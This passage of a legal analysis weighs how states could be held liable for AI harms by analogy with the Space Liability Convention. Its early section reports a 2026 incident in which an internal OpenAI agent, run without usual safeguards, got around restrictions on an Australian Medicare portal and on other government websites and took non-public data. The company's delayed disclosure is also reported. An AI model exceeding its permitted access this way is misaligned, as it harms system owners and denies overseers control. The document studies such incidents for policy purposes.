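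The human rights route is also of little use against the United States, which hosts many of the leading developers. The United States has ratified the treaty the Committee monitors, but not the protocol that lets individuals complain to the Committee, and it has long denied that the treaty protects people outside its territory. It has not joined the American Convention on Human Rights either. The article makes a plausible case that states should already be regulating dangerous AI, but it gives State E no practical way to get compensation.

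### The Medicare incident

In June 2026, OpenAI was running an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent got around the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents that the government tabled in parliament, dates this to the early morning of 19 June in Australia. Other reports give 18 June.

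OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs. It did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the message the next day. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the impact as low and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office heard about it four days later.

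OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or deleted anything. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the company said the information the agent accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". The government initially thought the agent's contact with three other public websites had been normal. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI had confirmed by October that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites.

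Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare intrusion if the company had not reported it.

Australia has since concentrated on its own laws. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and announced a new AI safety regulator. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 requiring AI companies to disclose cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour. The review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting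 After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. A company could be guilty if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This is much like due diligence, except that the duty falls on the company instead of its government.

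OpenAI is unlikely to face charges for the June intrusion. Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026), a Hungarian report drawing on Australian media, says the company probably committed no crime under current Australian law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police told the parliamentary inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Australia does not appear to have made a claim against the United States.

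### What Australia could claim from the United States

Under current law, the United States would probably not be responsible for the intrusion itself. OpenAI is a private company, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the American government ordered the research, controlled the agent or later adopted its conduct. Australia would instead have to argue that the United States had failed to exercise due diligence.

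The timing makes that difficult. OpenAI says it learned of the intrusion only in August, so Australia could hardly show that the American government knew about it in June. Australia could argue that the government should have foreseen the risk, but OpenAI's much more serious attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, came only in July. A claim over a later incident would be stronger. At the October hearing, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said that OpenAI had alerted New South Wales to another hack the previous week. By then the American government had received ample public warning.

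Australia would also need to identify a reasonable measure that the United States had failed to take. A law requiring companies to report such incidents is an obvious candidate. It could have shortened the four weeks between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but it would not have prevented the intrusion. Australia had no such law either, so it would be awkward for it to argue that the United States was unreasonable not to have one.

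Compulsory monitoring would be a better example. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, with an alarm if they used the internet in unauthorised ways. This suggests that monitoring was technically possible, but it does not suggest that a reasonable government would have required it by June.

If Australia overcame these obstacles, it could seek compensation for financial losses resulting from the American failure. The 2001 articles also provide for "satisfaction", such as an acknowledgement of the breach or a formal apology. The apology would have to come from the United States rather than OpenAI. Satisfaction might be the main remedy for an intrusion with so little material effect.

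If the United States counted as the host state under a rule modelled on the launching-state rule, Australia could ignore most of these questions, including what the US government knew and whether its laws were reasonable. OpenAI's admission that the agent was its own would settle a point that could be very hard to prove against a company that stayed silent.

But Australia would still have to show damage as the Convention defines it, and reading non-public statistics harms neither people nor property. The agent also created a small test file on the server, but that would hardly count as property damage.

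The remaining losses are the costs of investigating the intrusion and securing the portal. Canada recovered part of its search costs after Cosmos 954, but it could argue that radioactive debris had made its land unfit for use. Australia would have needed to fix the flaw in the Medicare portal even if the agent had never found it. Its best claim would be for the extra cost of finding out what the agent had done, but even that would depend on how the treaty defined recoverable losses.

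Liability without fault would therefore have made little financial difference in this case. It would matter far more if an agent wiped the portal's data or disabled a hospital. Australia would still face the same problems under due diligence, because worse damage does not prove that the United States was careless. Under a rule like the Space Liability Convention's, Australia could claim the cost of repairs without discussing American regulation, provided the treaty counted lost data or disabled computers as property damage.

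The table compares what a victim state must show under existing due diligence rules with what it must show under the Liability Convention for damage on the ground.

| Due diligence | Liability Convention |
|---|---|
| The duty binds the other state and covers the activity | Both states are parties to the Convention |
| The harm came from the other state's territory or from an activity under its control | The other state launched the object, procured the launch, or supplied the territory or facility |
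| The other state knew or should have known of the risk | No proof of knowledge needed |
| It failed to take measures that were reasonable at the time | No proof of carelessness needed |
| Its failure led to the harm | The space object caused the damage |
| The harm was serious, and any money claimed is for a financial loss | The damage was to life, health or property |

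## Which state is liable: the launching-state test and an equivalent for AI

A victim state claiming under the Liability Convention must identify a launching state. Article I(c) defines this as a state that launches a space object or procures its launch, or one whose territory or facility is used for the launch, so a single launch can have several launching states.

### The four links in Article I(c)

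A state launches an object when it carries out the launch, for example through its space agency. A state procures a launch when it gets someone else to carry it out. Pedrazzi gives the example of a state that owns a satellite and pays another state to put it in orbit. The equally authoritative French text of the Convention describes the procuring state as one *qui fait lancer* the object, or roughly, one that "has the object launched".

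The territory link depends only on where the rocket takes off. The facility link covers a state that owns or runs a launch site, even on another state's land. Russia rents the Baikonur launch site from Kazakhstan, so a launch there uses Kazakh territory and a Russian facility.

"Launching" includes an attempted launch, so the launching states can also be liable if a rocket explodes before reaching space. "Space object" includes the object's parts and the rocket that carried it. The same states are therefore liable for damage caused by a spent rocket stage and, on the usual view, by debris from a satellite that stopped working years ago.

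### Joint liability and recourse

Suppose Chile's government pays Japan's space agency to launch a weather satellite from a base that France runs in Kenya. Chile procures the launch, Japan carries it out, Kenya supplies the territory and France supplies the facility. A stage of the rocket then falls on a port in Indonesia and causes $40 million in damage.

States that launch an object together are jointly and severally liable under Article V, so Indonesia can demand the full $40 million from any of the four. It does not have to work out which of them made the mistake or claim a share from each. It would probably choose a government that could easily pay.

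If Indonesia chooses France and France pays the full $40 million, France can claim money back from the others. Suppose the four had agreed in advance that Japan would bear 50% of any compensation, Chile 30%, France 15% and Kenya 5%. France would recover $20 million from Japan, $12 million from Chile and $2 million from Kenya, and bear the remaining $6 million itself. If Chile refused to pay, France would lose another $12 million but Indonesia would keep all its money, so the states that chose to work together bear the risk that one of them is unreliable.

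Without an agreement, France would still have a right to claim from the others, but Article V has no formula for the shares. Article IV has one for collisions between two states' space objects that harm a third state. The two states divide the cost according to fault, or equally if they cannot establish how much each was at fault. If the four states in the example used the equal split, each would pay $10 million.

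Article V also has a small gap, because it expressly treats the territory and facility states as participants in a joint launch but does not mention a state that procured it. Chile could argue that it had only bought a service. Pedrazzi applies joint and several liability to every launching state, which better fits the Convention's aim of prompt and full compensation.

An international organisation that has accepted the Convention's obligations, such as the European Space Agency, shares liability with those of its member states that have joined the Convention. The victim must claim from the organisation first, and can turn to the members only if the organisation has not paid within six months of the amount being settled. An AI laboratory run jointly by several governments would need a similar rule.

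### Where the test breaks down

The Convention does not expressly deal with private launches, but it covers most of them because a rocket usually takes off from some state's territory. From 1999 to 2014, however, a company called Sea Launch launched rockets from a floating platform on the high seas in the Pacific, outside any state's territory. Its founding partners were American, Russian, Ukrainian and Norwegian firms, and the platform flew the Liberian flag.

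When a private company launches an object from the high seas for a private customer, no state launches the object, pays for the launch or supplies the land, on a literal reading of the Convention. Some writers conclude that the Convention does not apply. According to Pedrazzi, the prevailing reading of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty solves the problem by treating the company's national state as the one "which launches". Writers who regard the Outer Space Treaty as largely customary law would apply this solution even to a state that had joined only the Liability Convention.

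This solution closes the gap, but it makes the word "procures" harder to interpret. On a narrow reading, only a government that buys a launch procures it. But if a company's conduct counts as its state's own, the state has arguably procured any launch the company buys abroad, even if the government paid nothing. Other cases are harder, such as a government that pays for one camera on a commercial satellite, or promises to buy the pictures and so makes the launch affordable. The Convention does not specify how much involvement is enough, and no Claims Commission has ever sat to decide the question.

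Selling a satellite in orbit can leave one state liable for a satellite that a company in another state controls. Suppose a British company launches a satellite from Scotland and sells it five years later to a company in Peru, a country that had no part in the launch. Britain remains a launching state because the rocket took off from its territory. Peru does not become one, because the definition refers only to the launch. If the satellite falls on a house in Portugal, Britain must pay for the damage, even though Peruvian engineers now steer the satellite and Peru probably has to supervise them.

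Britain's position would be much the same if the owner had never sold the satellite but had lost contact with it. The Convention sets no end date for a launching state's liability and makes no exception for a state that can no longer control the object. Victims benefit because they always know that some state is liable, but a state that supplied only a launch site may have to pay for an accident decades later.

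### Registration and resolution 59/115

The Registration Convention of 1975 uses the same definition of a launching state and requires launching states to register their space objects. If an object has more than one launching state, they decide among themselves which one will register it. That state keeps a national register and gives the UN basic information, including the date and place of launch, the orbit and the object's general function.

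Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it while it is in space. Pedrazzi describes registration as a way of channelling responsibility and liability onto one state, though the other launching states can still be liable. In the Indonesian port example, registration by Japan would give Indonesia an obvious government to approach, but France could still be liable.

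Registration does not solve the problem of sales in orbit, because only a launching state can be the state of registry. Peru could not simply take over Britain's entry. The two governments could agree that Peru would reimburse Britain for any compensation it paid, but Portugal could still claim from Britain.

In December 2004 the UN General Assembly addressed some of these problems in resolution 59/115, on applying the concept of the launching state. It recommended that states consider passing laws to authorise and supervise private space activities under their jurisdiction, and making agreements about liability for joint launches. It also called for states to voluntarily share information on how they handle transfers of ownership in orbit. The resolution is not binding and did not change the definition of a launching state.

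Pedrazzi reads "jurisdiction" in the resolution as covering both activities on a state's territory and activities of its nationals. Most national space laws cover both. Governments may have written them this way only to protect themselves in case their obligations are read broadly, but Pedrazzi thinks the practice still supports the broad reading.

### The UK–New Zealand arrangement

Britain and New Zealand have tried to settle in advance how to divide liability for satellite servicing, in which one spacecraft approaches another to refuel, repair or remove it. One state may be involved through the launch, another through the servicing spacecraft and a third through the satellite being serviced. The UK Space Agency's *UK and New Zealand agree blueprint for satellite removal and servicing missions* (2024) describes principles for allocating liability among the states involved at different stages,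 within the framework of the Liability Convention.

The UK and New Zealand space agencies signed the arrangement in Milan on 17 October 2024, but the UK agency did not publish a summary until 4 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *UK Publishes Summary of UK-New Zealand Satellite-Servicing Liability Framework* (2026), the arrangement is not binding and divides a mission into five stages: launch, intermediary operations, transfer of the servicing spacecraft, servicing, and disposal of the client. It identifies launching states by their links to the servicing spacecraft, the client, the launch vehicle or an intermediary vehicle. It also allows for other states with a direct interest, including after one operator hands over to another.

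While one spacecraft services another, the states linked to the two spacecraft may split liability equally and, where appropriate, waive claims against each other. A separate agreement for each mission would settle details such as insurance, registration and how to handle claims by other states.

In slides for the UN's space committee, *Presentation to UN COPUOS on enabling multi-state active debris removal* (2024), the two governments proposed that the liability of a state involved only in the launch should end once the servicing spacecraft reached the agreed orbit. The slides predate the signing, so the final terms may differ.

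An arrangement between two governments cannot take away a third state's rights under Article V. If a servicing mission dropped debris on Indonesia, Indonesia could still demand full compensation from a state whose liability, under the arrangement, had ended once the spacecraft reached orbit. That state would then have to recover the money from its partners, and a non-binding arrangement would give it a weaker basis than a treaty or a binding mission agreement.

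The arrangement is also untested. The summary names no mission, although the two countries have invited others to discuss joining. Britain will waive operators' liability to third parties for servicing missions launched before the end of 2030, according to the UK Space Agency's *Written ministerial statement on laying the departmental minute*. More of the cost of an accident could therefore fall on the state. The idea of dividing liability by stage is still useful for AI, because different states may be involved in training a model and in running it.

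### The hospital example in full

The AI version of Article I(c) developed here is original analysis, and the hospital example provides a way to test it.

A company incorporated in State A trains a model in a data centre in State B and keeps the master copy of the model's weights there. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. The company sends a second copy to a data centre in State C and serves customers from there.

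A software contractor in State D runs an agent on the model to find out why a client's invoices are not arriving. The agent uses a shared password to enter a hospital network in State E and changes settings without permission. As a result, doctors lose access to the admissions and laboratory systems for four days. Nobody intended the disruption. Repairs cost $30 million. No government funded the model, bought it or licensed its release. We assume for now that the treaty covers State E's losses.

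The drafters of an AI treaty would first have to decide what corresponds to a launch. A satellite is launched once, but a company may train, test, release and update a model over many months. Release is the most visible of these events, but a treaty that applied only to released models would not have covered the Medicare incident, in which OpenAI was using an agent internally. The Liability Convention covers attempted launches, and an AI treaty could similarly cover training and testing.

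### Six ways to identify the host state

The table applies six possible links to the hospital example.

| Link to the model | Closest equivalent in space law | Host state in the example | How a company could avoid a particular state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's place of incorporation | Nationality, under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty | A | Put the model in a foreign subsidiary |
| Training site | Territory or facility | B | Use a foreign data centre for the next model |
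| Place where the weights are held | None | B and C | Move the files |
| Place from which the model is served | None | C | Send requests to another data centre |
| State that funds or buys the model | Procuring a launch | None | Refuse the state's money |
| State that licenses the release | Authorisation, under Article VI | None | Release the model from a state that requires no licence |

**Incorporation** would be easy for State E to prove from a public register. It would also place liability on a government that can regulate the whole company, including its work abroad. But the company could create a subsidiary in a small state, transfer the model to it and leave that state with a bill it could not pay. Shipowners use flags of convenience in a similar way. The treaty could prevent this by also making the state of the parent company that actually controls the developer liable. To avoid the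 rule, the company would then have to move its real headquarters, which is much harder than registering a subsidiary.

**The training site** is the closest equivalent of a launch site. A frontier training run needs a large data centre and a lot of electricity, so moving it once it has started would be expensive. But the company could train its next model in another country or divide the work between several. State E would also need the company's records to know where training took place, and State B might have known almost nothing about the model except how much power the building used. Under the 1972 Convention, a state that supplies a launch facility is also liable, so an AI treaty would have to specify whether the same applied to the state of a foreign company that owned the data centre.

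**The location of the weights** is a poor test because files are easy to copy. State B would be liable for the master copy and State C for the one used to serve customers, but a state with only a forgotten backup might be liable too. The company could delete a copy or send it abroad within hours. This link might be useful in rules on protecting models from theft, but it is weak evidence of who created the risk to the hospitals.

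**The place of service** identifies a state that may be able to stop the harm, since State C could order the data centre to shut the model down. But a company with data centres in many countries can change where it handles a request from one minute to the next, so State E would again depend on the company's records. If the treaty copies the Liability Convention's exclusion of a launching state's own nationals, and State E also had one of the data centres that served the model, its hospitals could lose their right to compensation. A broad definition of the host state therefore makes more governments liable but may leave fewer victims able to claim.

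**Funding or buying** raises the same question as procuring a launch. A defence ministry that orders a new model and pays for its training is clearly involved in creating it, while a tax office that buys a thousand subscriptions is just a customer. Research grants, cheap electricity and shares owned by a state investment fund fall between the two. If such support created liability, a company could refuse public money and a cautious government might stop offering it, even for safety research. The treaty could limit this link to a state that ordered the model or paid for a large part of its training. No state would be liable under that rule in the hospital example, but it would cover governments that develop AI through contractors.

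**Licensing** creates the most obvious bad incentive, because a state could escape liability by not requiring a licence. In the hospital example, State A would owe nothing because it had no licensing system. Authorisation makes sense as an extra link, in line with the Canadian delegate's suggestion about foreign space companies, but liability should not depend on it.

None of the six links covers State D, where the customer ran the agent. Leaving it out is probably right for a contractor who used the model normally, since State D had no more to do with creating the model than any other country with customers. If the contractor had told the agent to ignore passwords and permissions, a fair recourse rule might let the host state recover money from State D. But State E should not have to settle that question before being paid.

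### Open weights, fine-tuned copies and stolen models

The links give quite different results when someone other than the developer runs the model. If a developer releases open weights, anyone can download the model, run it, and fine-tune it (train it further to change how it behaves). The table shows which state each link would make liable.

| Link to the model | Open weights | Fine-tuned copy | Stolen model |
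|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Developer's state | Developer's state, and perhaps that of whoever changed the model | Developer's state |
| Training site | State of the original training | That state, and perhaps the state where fine-tuning took place | State of the original training |
| Weights held | Every state with a copy | Every state with a copy of the changed model | State where the thief keeps it, and those with the developer's copies |
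| Place of service | State where the user runs it | State where the changed model runs | State where the thief runs it |
| Funding or buying | State that funded or bought the original | That state, and perhaps one that funded the changes | State that funded or bought the original |
| Licensing | State that licensed the open release | That state, unless its licence excluded changed copies | None, if no state had licensed a release |

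Like the launching-state test, a test based on where the developer is incorporated or where the model was trained keeps the original state liable whatever happens later. The drawback, as with a satellite sold in orbit, is that the state remains liable for something it no longer controls. Once the developer has published the weights, that state cannot recall every copy or supervise every user. A test based on where the model is served follows the person running it, but that person may be anonymous or may have moved the model across several borders.

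A treaty would need to define when a fine-tuned copy becomes a new model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act include a rough test for a similar question. A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A treaty could use the same threshold to decide when the modifier's state becomes a host state.

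A small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, so under the one-third rule the original developer's state could remain solely liable for a model that somebody else had deliberately made dangerous. It would be fairer to make the modifier's state jointly liable for damage the change causes, regardless of how much computing power the change used. State E could still claim from the original host state if it could not find the modifier.

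The Liability Convention has no exception for a satellite that a thief takes over, which suggests that the original host state should remain liable for a stolen model. The defence of gross negligence or intent on the claimant's side might help the host state if a criminal from State E stole the model and attacked the hospitals, but not if the criminal came from State D. Governments may find this too harsh. They could instead require the host state to pay but let it recover the full amount from a state that carried out the theft.

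### Combining the links

The launching-state test is difficult to avoid partly because a state can be liable on any of several grounds. If a company moves its launch site, another state may still be liable because it procured the launch or supplied the facility. An AI treaty should also use several grounds for liability rather than rely on one.

The best test would probably hold liable both the state of the developer's controlling parent and the state where the company carried out most of the training, with a narrow procurement rule for governments. These links would be fixed when the model was finished, so a company could not later end a host state's liability by moving files or changing data centres, and State E would not have to trace the route of a single request.

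In the hospital example, States A and B would be jointly liable for the $30 million, and State E could claim the full amount from State A. If A and B had agreed to split compensation 80–20, A could then recover $6 million from B. They could also agree to end B's share once the finished model left B's territory, an approach Britain and New Zealand proposed for launches. Under that agreement, A would bear the whole cost, but E could still claim from B if A did not pay.

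State B might object that it had only supplied a data centre. Giving it a very small share of the liability, or agreeing with State A on an end date to its liability, would partly answer that objection. A complete exemption would be riskier because a developer based in a state outside the treaty could train its model in a treaty state, and the hospitals would have nobody to claim from.

### Which models should count

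The Liability Convention sets no minimum size for a space object, but few people can launch one, so there are few cases. Almost anyone can make a small AI model, so an equivalent rule for AI with no minimum size would make governments liable for a huge amount of ordinary software.

Current AI laws often use training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, to help decide which models they cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities that can create "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The provider can dispute the classification, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on developers whose annual revenue,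 including their affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million.

The revenue test would be unsuitable for compensation. A hospital's loss does not depend on how much the developer earns, and victims need state liability more when the developer is small than when it is rich. Compute is a better test because a company can measure it before any harm occurs. But it is only a rough guide to danger, since companies keep finding ways to build more capable models with less compute.

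Such a number may become outdated as technology changes, as the history of territorial waters suggests. Von der Dunk's *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law* (2025) recounts that states once claimed the sea as far as a cannon on the shore could fire. In practice the limit became three nautical miles, but guns improved and some states had better ones than others. In 1982 states agreed on a maximum of twelve nautical miles, which was not based on any technology. The United States has opposed fixing the altitude at which space begins, partly because new technology might make the chosen figure a problem.

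A compute limit will probably become outdated faster than the three-mile limit did. Twelve miles can remain a sensible boundary however good artillery becomes, but the same amount of compute may soon produce a much more dangerous model. The treaty should therefore treat the threshold as a presumption, as the EU does. An expert body could regularly review the figure and add models that fall below it but perform well on tests of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems.

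State E would also have trouble proving that the model met the threshold, because it cannot know how much compute the company used and the company may have a good reason not to disclose it. If State E shows that a frontier developer's model probably caused the damage, the host state should have to prove that the model was below the threshold. Otherwise State E would face much of the difficulty that liability without fault was meant to remove.

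### A register of models

A register could identify the host states before an accident. Each entry could give the model's name and version, the developer and its controlling parent, the training sites, the amount of compute used, the date training finished and any government that ordered the model. The host states would choose one of themselves as the state of registry to receive claims and urgent questions, but all of them would still be liable.

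The EU's AI Act already provides part of such a system. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold for systemic risk, or after the provider learns that it will. The Commission must publish a list of these models. An international register would need earlier notice, because a model can do damage while the company is still training or testing it. The developer could open an entry before a large training run and complete it afterwards.

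The developer could give the state of registry a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights file, instead of the weights themselves. If investigators later recovered an exact copy of the file, they could check whether its code matched the registered one. But fine-tuning would change the code, and an attack through a company's servers might leave no copy to examine. State E would still need the company's records to connect the agent in its hospitals to an entry in the register.

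Governments can check the space register against what is in orbit, because radar and telescopes can track unregistered satellites too. A secret training run is harder to find, because a government might notice an unusually large data centre but could not tell from the outside which model a company was training there. Liability therefore should not depend on registration. If the company in the hospital example had never registered its model, States A and B should still have to pay.

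A register should also allow for changes after release, which the launching-state definition handles badly. If the company sold the model to a firm in State F, State F could take over the entry and become liable for later damage. It would be safer to keep State A liable too, though it might want its liability to end with the sale. State E could then claim from either state, and A could recover from F any compensation it paid. Otherwise, a developer could sell a dangerous model to a company in a state that could not afford to pay.

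## Liability without fault on the ground and liability for fault in orbit

Once a victim state has identified a launching state, what it must prove depends on what was damaged and where. If part of a satellite falls on a car in Lisbon, the launching state must pay even if its engineers did everything right. If the same satellite hits another satellite in orbit, the launching state pays only if somebody on its side was at fault.

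### Which standard applies to whom

Article II of the Liability Convention makes a launching state liable without fault for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight. Article III requires fault for damage elsewhere to another launching state's space object, or to people and property on board. The fault can be the state's own or that of "persons for whom it is responsible". Perry (2025), in *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before*, reads this phrase as covering a state's ordinary nationals as well as its agents.

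The standard is the same whoever owns the damaged property. If debris falls on a foreign satellite company's office, the company has the same protection as the bakery next door, even though the company knows far more about the risks of spaceflight.

Article IV deals with collisions that harm a third state. Suppose an Indian and a Japanese satellite collide, and the wreckage causes $10 million in damage to a warehouse in Peru. India and Japan are both absolutely liable, so Peru can demand the full sum from either without showing who caused the collision. The two governments then divide the cost according to fault. If Japan's operator was 70% to blame, Japan pays $7 million and India pays $3 million.

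If the wreckage hits a Brazilian satellite instead, Brazil has to prove fault. But Article IV refers to the fault of "either" of the two states. On a literal reading, Brazil could prove Japan's fault and still collect everything from India, which would then have to recover the money from Japan. *Fault Liability for Third Party Damage in Space* (Hertzfeld, 2010) questioned whether this rule was still useful, because the amount of debris and the technology for tracking it had changed so much since the 1960s.

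### Why people on the ground get more protection

The French delegate argued for absolute liability on the basis that the victim had been passive and gained nothing. Li (2024), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, adds that the launching states controlled their missions and would probably hold the important evidence after an accident, so a victim who had to prove negligence might never succeed. Somebody asleep at home also can't do anything to avoid a falling rocket stage, so guaranteed compensation would not make that person less careful.

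Two satellite operators are in a different position from people on the ground. Both chose to be in orbit, both benefit from it, and they expose each other to much the same risk. If one always had to pay for a collision, the other would have less reason to use fuel to avoid it. A fault rule gives both a reason to be careful, if both can see a collision coming and steer.

### The defences in Article VI and the exclusions in Article VII

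Perry thinks "absolute" is the wrong word for the rule for damage on the ground and calls it strict liability, because Article VI allows one defence. The launching state can reduce what it owes to the extent that it proves the claimant state, or a person that state represents, caused the damage intentionally or through gross negligence, which requires more than ordinary carelessness.

Suppose Canada warns Chile that a rocket stage is about to fall on a particular airport. The airport's managers ignore the warning and keep the runway open, and the stage destroys an aircraft worth $50 million. If a Claims Commission found that 40% of the loss resulted from the managers' gross negligence, Canada would owe $30 million. Perry expects this defence to be hard to prove.

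A launching state loses even this defence if it broke international law in the activities that caused the damage. For example, a government that used a satellite in an illegal attack could not reduce the compensation it owed by showing that the victim was grossly negligent.

Article VI concerns only absolute liability. If two satellites collide because both operators were careless, and no third state is harmed, the Convention has no formula for dividing the loss. A commission would have to rely on the general reference to "justice and equity" in Article XII.

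Article VII excludes damage to the launching state's own nationals. It also excludes damage to foreigners while they are helping to operate the space object, or while they are close to a planned launch or recovery area at the launching state's invitation. A Brazilian engineer who helps to operate a French satellite has accepted some of the risk, unlike a Brazilian farmer under its path.

A launching state's nationals must rely on their own country's law, which may not help them in orbit. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), a widow sued the American government after her husband, who worked for a government contractor, died in an accident in Antarctica. The Supreme Court held that the statute allowing such claims did not cover a region without a sovereign. Perry concludes that it does not cover outer space either. An American injured there by an American government satellite might therefore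 have no claim under the statute or the Convention.

### What counts as fault

*State liability for space object collisions*, by Dennerley, points out that the Convention defines neither fault nor a standard of care. According to Li, the drafters left the standard out on purpose because collisions in orbit seemed unlikely and an argument over the definition could have delayed the treaty. Perry thinks fault could mean negligence, or creating a foreseeable and unreasonable risk, but no commission has confirmed this.

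One way to fill the gap is to look at what careful operators already do. In Bratu, Makapela and colleagues' *Space Liability*, a set of short commentaries from the International Institute of Space Law, Gabriele Redigonda suggests measuring care against non-binding guidelines, such as those the UN's space committee adopted in 2019 on the long-term sustainability of space activities. Tracking data could help show whether an operator followed them. Perry also suggests that breaking a published standard, such as NASA's rules on limiting debris, could be evidence of negligence.

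But standards for moving a satellite differ. According to *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (2024), NASA's threshold is a collision risk of 1 in 10,000, while SpaceX's Starlink network uses 1 in 100,000. At an estimated risk of 1 in 50,000, an operator following NASA's rule would not move its satellite, but one following Starlink's would. If the first operator's satellite is then hit, the operator can argue that it followed a respected space agency's rule. The other side can answer that a stricter rule was workable, since a company with thousands of satellites uses it.

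Even with an agreed standard, a victim has to show what caused the damage. Kerr notes in *Liability for space debris collisions and the Kessler Syndrome (part 1)* that the Convention does not define "caused by" and that the test for causation is unclear. Fragments too small to track can destroy a satellite. Perry discusses a proposal to divide such losses among spacefaring states according to each state's estimated share of the unidentified debris. This would compensate victims, but Perry doubts that states would agree to amend the Convention.

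Dividing liability by market share could also be useful for AI, because investigators may find that an AI agent broke into a hospital's computer systems but be unable to tell which developer's model it used. But a developer's market share would be a poor guide to its share of the damage, because one developer might have much better safeguards than another.

### Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251

*Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris in Outer Space* reports that a working American satellite, Iridium 33, and a defunct Russian one, Cosmos 2251, collided 776 kilometres above the Earth on 10 February 2009. The collision destroyed both and left roughly 2,000 fragments large enough to track.

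Only Iridium could have prevented the collision that day, because it controlled Iridium 33, while Cosmos 2251 had stopped working in the mid-1990s and could not manoeuvre. But the warning signs were weak. A public forecasting service had predicted that the satellites would miss each other by more than 500 metres, and other pairs of objects looked more dangerous that day. Iridium ran a network of 66 satellites and received hundreds of reports of close approaches every week. Moving a satellite after every report would have wasted fuel and could have created new risks. The American military had better tracking data, but it did not then check every commercial satellite for possible collisions.

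If the United States had claimed for the loss of Iridium 33, it could have argued that Russia was at fault for leaving Cosmos 2251, a dead satellite, in a busy orbit for more than a decade. Russia could have answered that no binding rule required it to remove the satellite. The UN's guidelines on space debris were voluntary and dated from 2007, long after Cosmos 2251 had stopped working. Russia could also have argued that any fault was American, because Iridium could steer its satellite and the American military had the best data. The United States would then have replied that, based on the forecast, this had looked like one of many harmless close approaches.

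A Russian rocket had launched Iridium 33 from Baikonur in 1997, so Russia was a launching state of both satellites. It could also have argued that the United States was not a launching state of Iridium 33, because a private company had bought the launch. The prevailing reading of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty would probably defeat that argument by treating the company's purchase as the United States' own.

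Neither government made a formal claim, so nothing was decided. Iridium had a spare satellite in orbit and moved it into the gap within weeks, which limited the damage to its business. The United States may also have been wary of asking a commission to define fault, since it had many dead satellites of its own, but this is a guess.

On the known facts, fault would have been hard to prove against either side. Iridium therefore bore its own loss, as normally happens when no one is at fault in an accident. Brazil would have faced the same difficulty if a fragment had later destroyed a Brazilian satellite, but it would not have had to prove fault if a fragment had fallen on a house in Brazil.

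### Satellites that steer themselves

In 2009 a person would have decided whether to move Iridium 33, but software now makes many of these decisions. *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law* (Ormsbee, 2025) reports that SpaceX's satellites made tens of thousands of autonomous manoeuvres to avoid collisions in the first half of 2024. The European Space Agency is prototyping a system that would handle everything from assessing the risk to carrying out the manoeuvre, according to *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (2026).

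Two such systems could each choose a sensible manoeuvre and still cause their satellites to collide. In 2021 a Starlink satellite came dangerously close to one belonging to OneWeb, a rival internet network. Ormsbee says that both companies' automated systems detected the danger and that the incident started a debate about how such systems should communicate. The Outer Space Treaty requires states to consult before activities that might cause harmful interference, but governments cannot consult in the time software takes to choose a manoeuvre.

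Lawyers disagree about how badly this damages the fault standard. *AI in orbit*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes a "near-total erosion" of fault, partly because even an AI system's creators may not be able to explain its decisions. *Space AI* (2025) makes the narrower claim that the law does not specify how to judge fault when a model makes an error or encounters conditions unlike those in its training.

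Software cannot be negligent, but people decide whether to install it, how to test it, where to set its thresholds and how to monitor it, and a commission can judge those decisions. Fault liability leaves a gap only when everyone acted reasonably and the software still failed, because the victim then gets nothing. The same gap exists without AI, as the Iridium collision showed.

Under most recent proposals, fault would depend on human decisions. Ormsbee wants operators to disclose how much they rely on automation, using the licences that the United States already requires for launches and radio frequencies. He also suggests a "reasonable person" standard for reckless use of new kinds of autonomy, and says that a state at fault should pay for damage from the resulting debris as well as for the first collision. Li would classify systems by how far a human can control or override them, and apply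 stricter safety standards to the more autonomous ones. After an accident, a commission would examine the system's design, programming and operation, including how it handled unexpected conditions.

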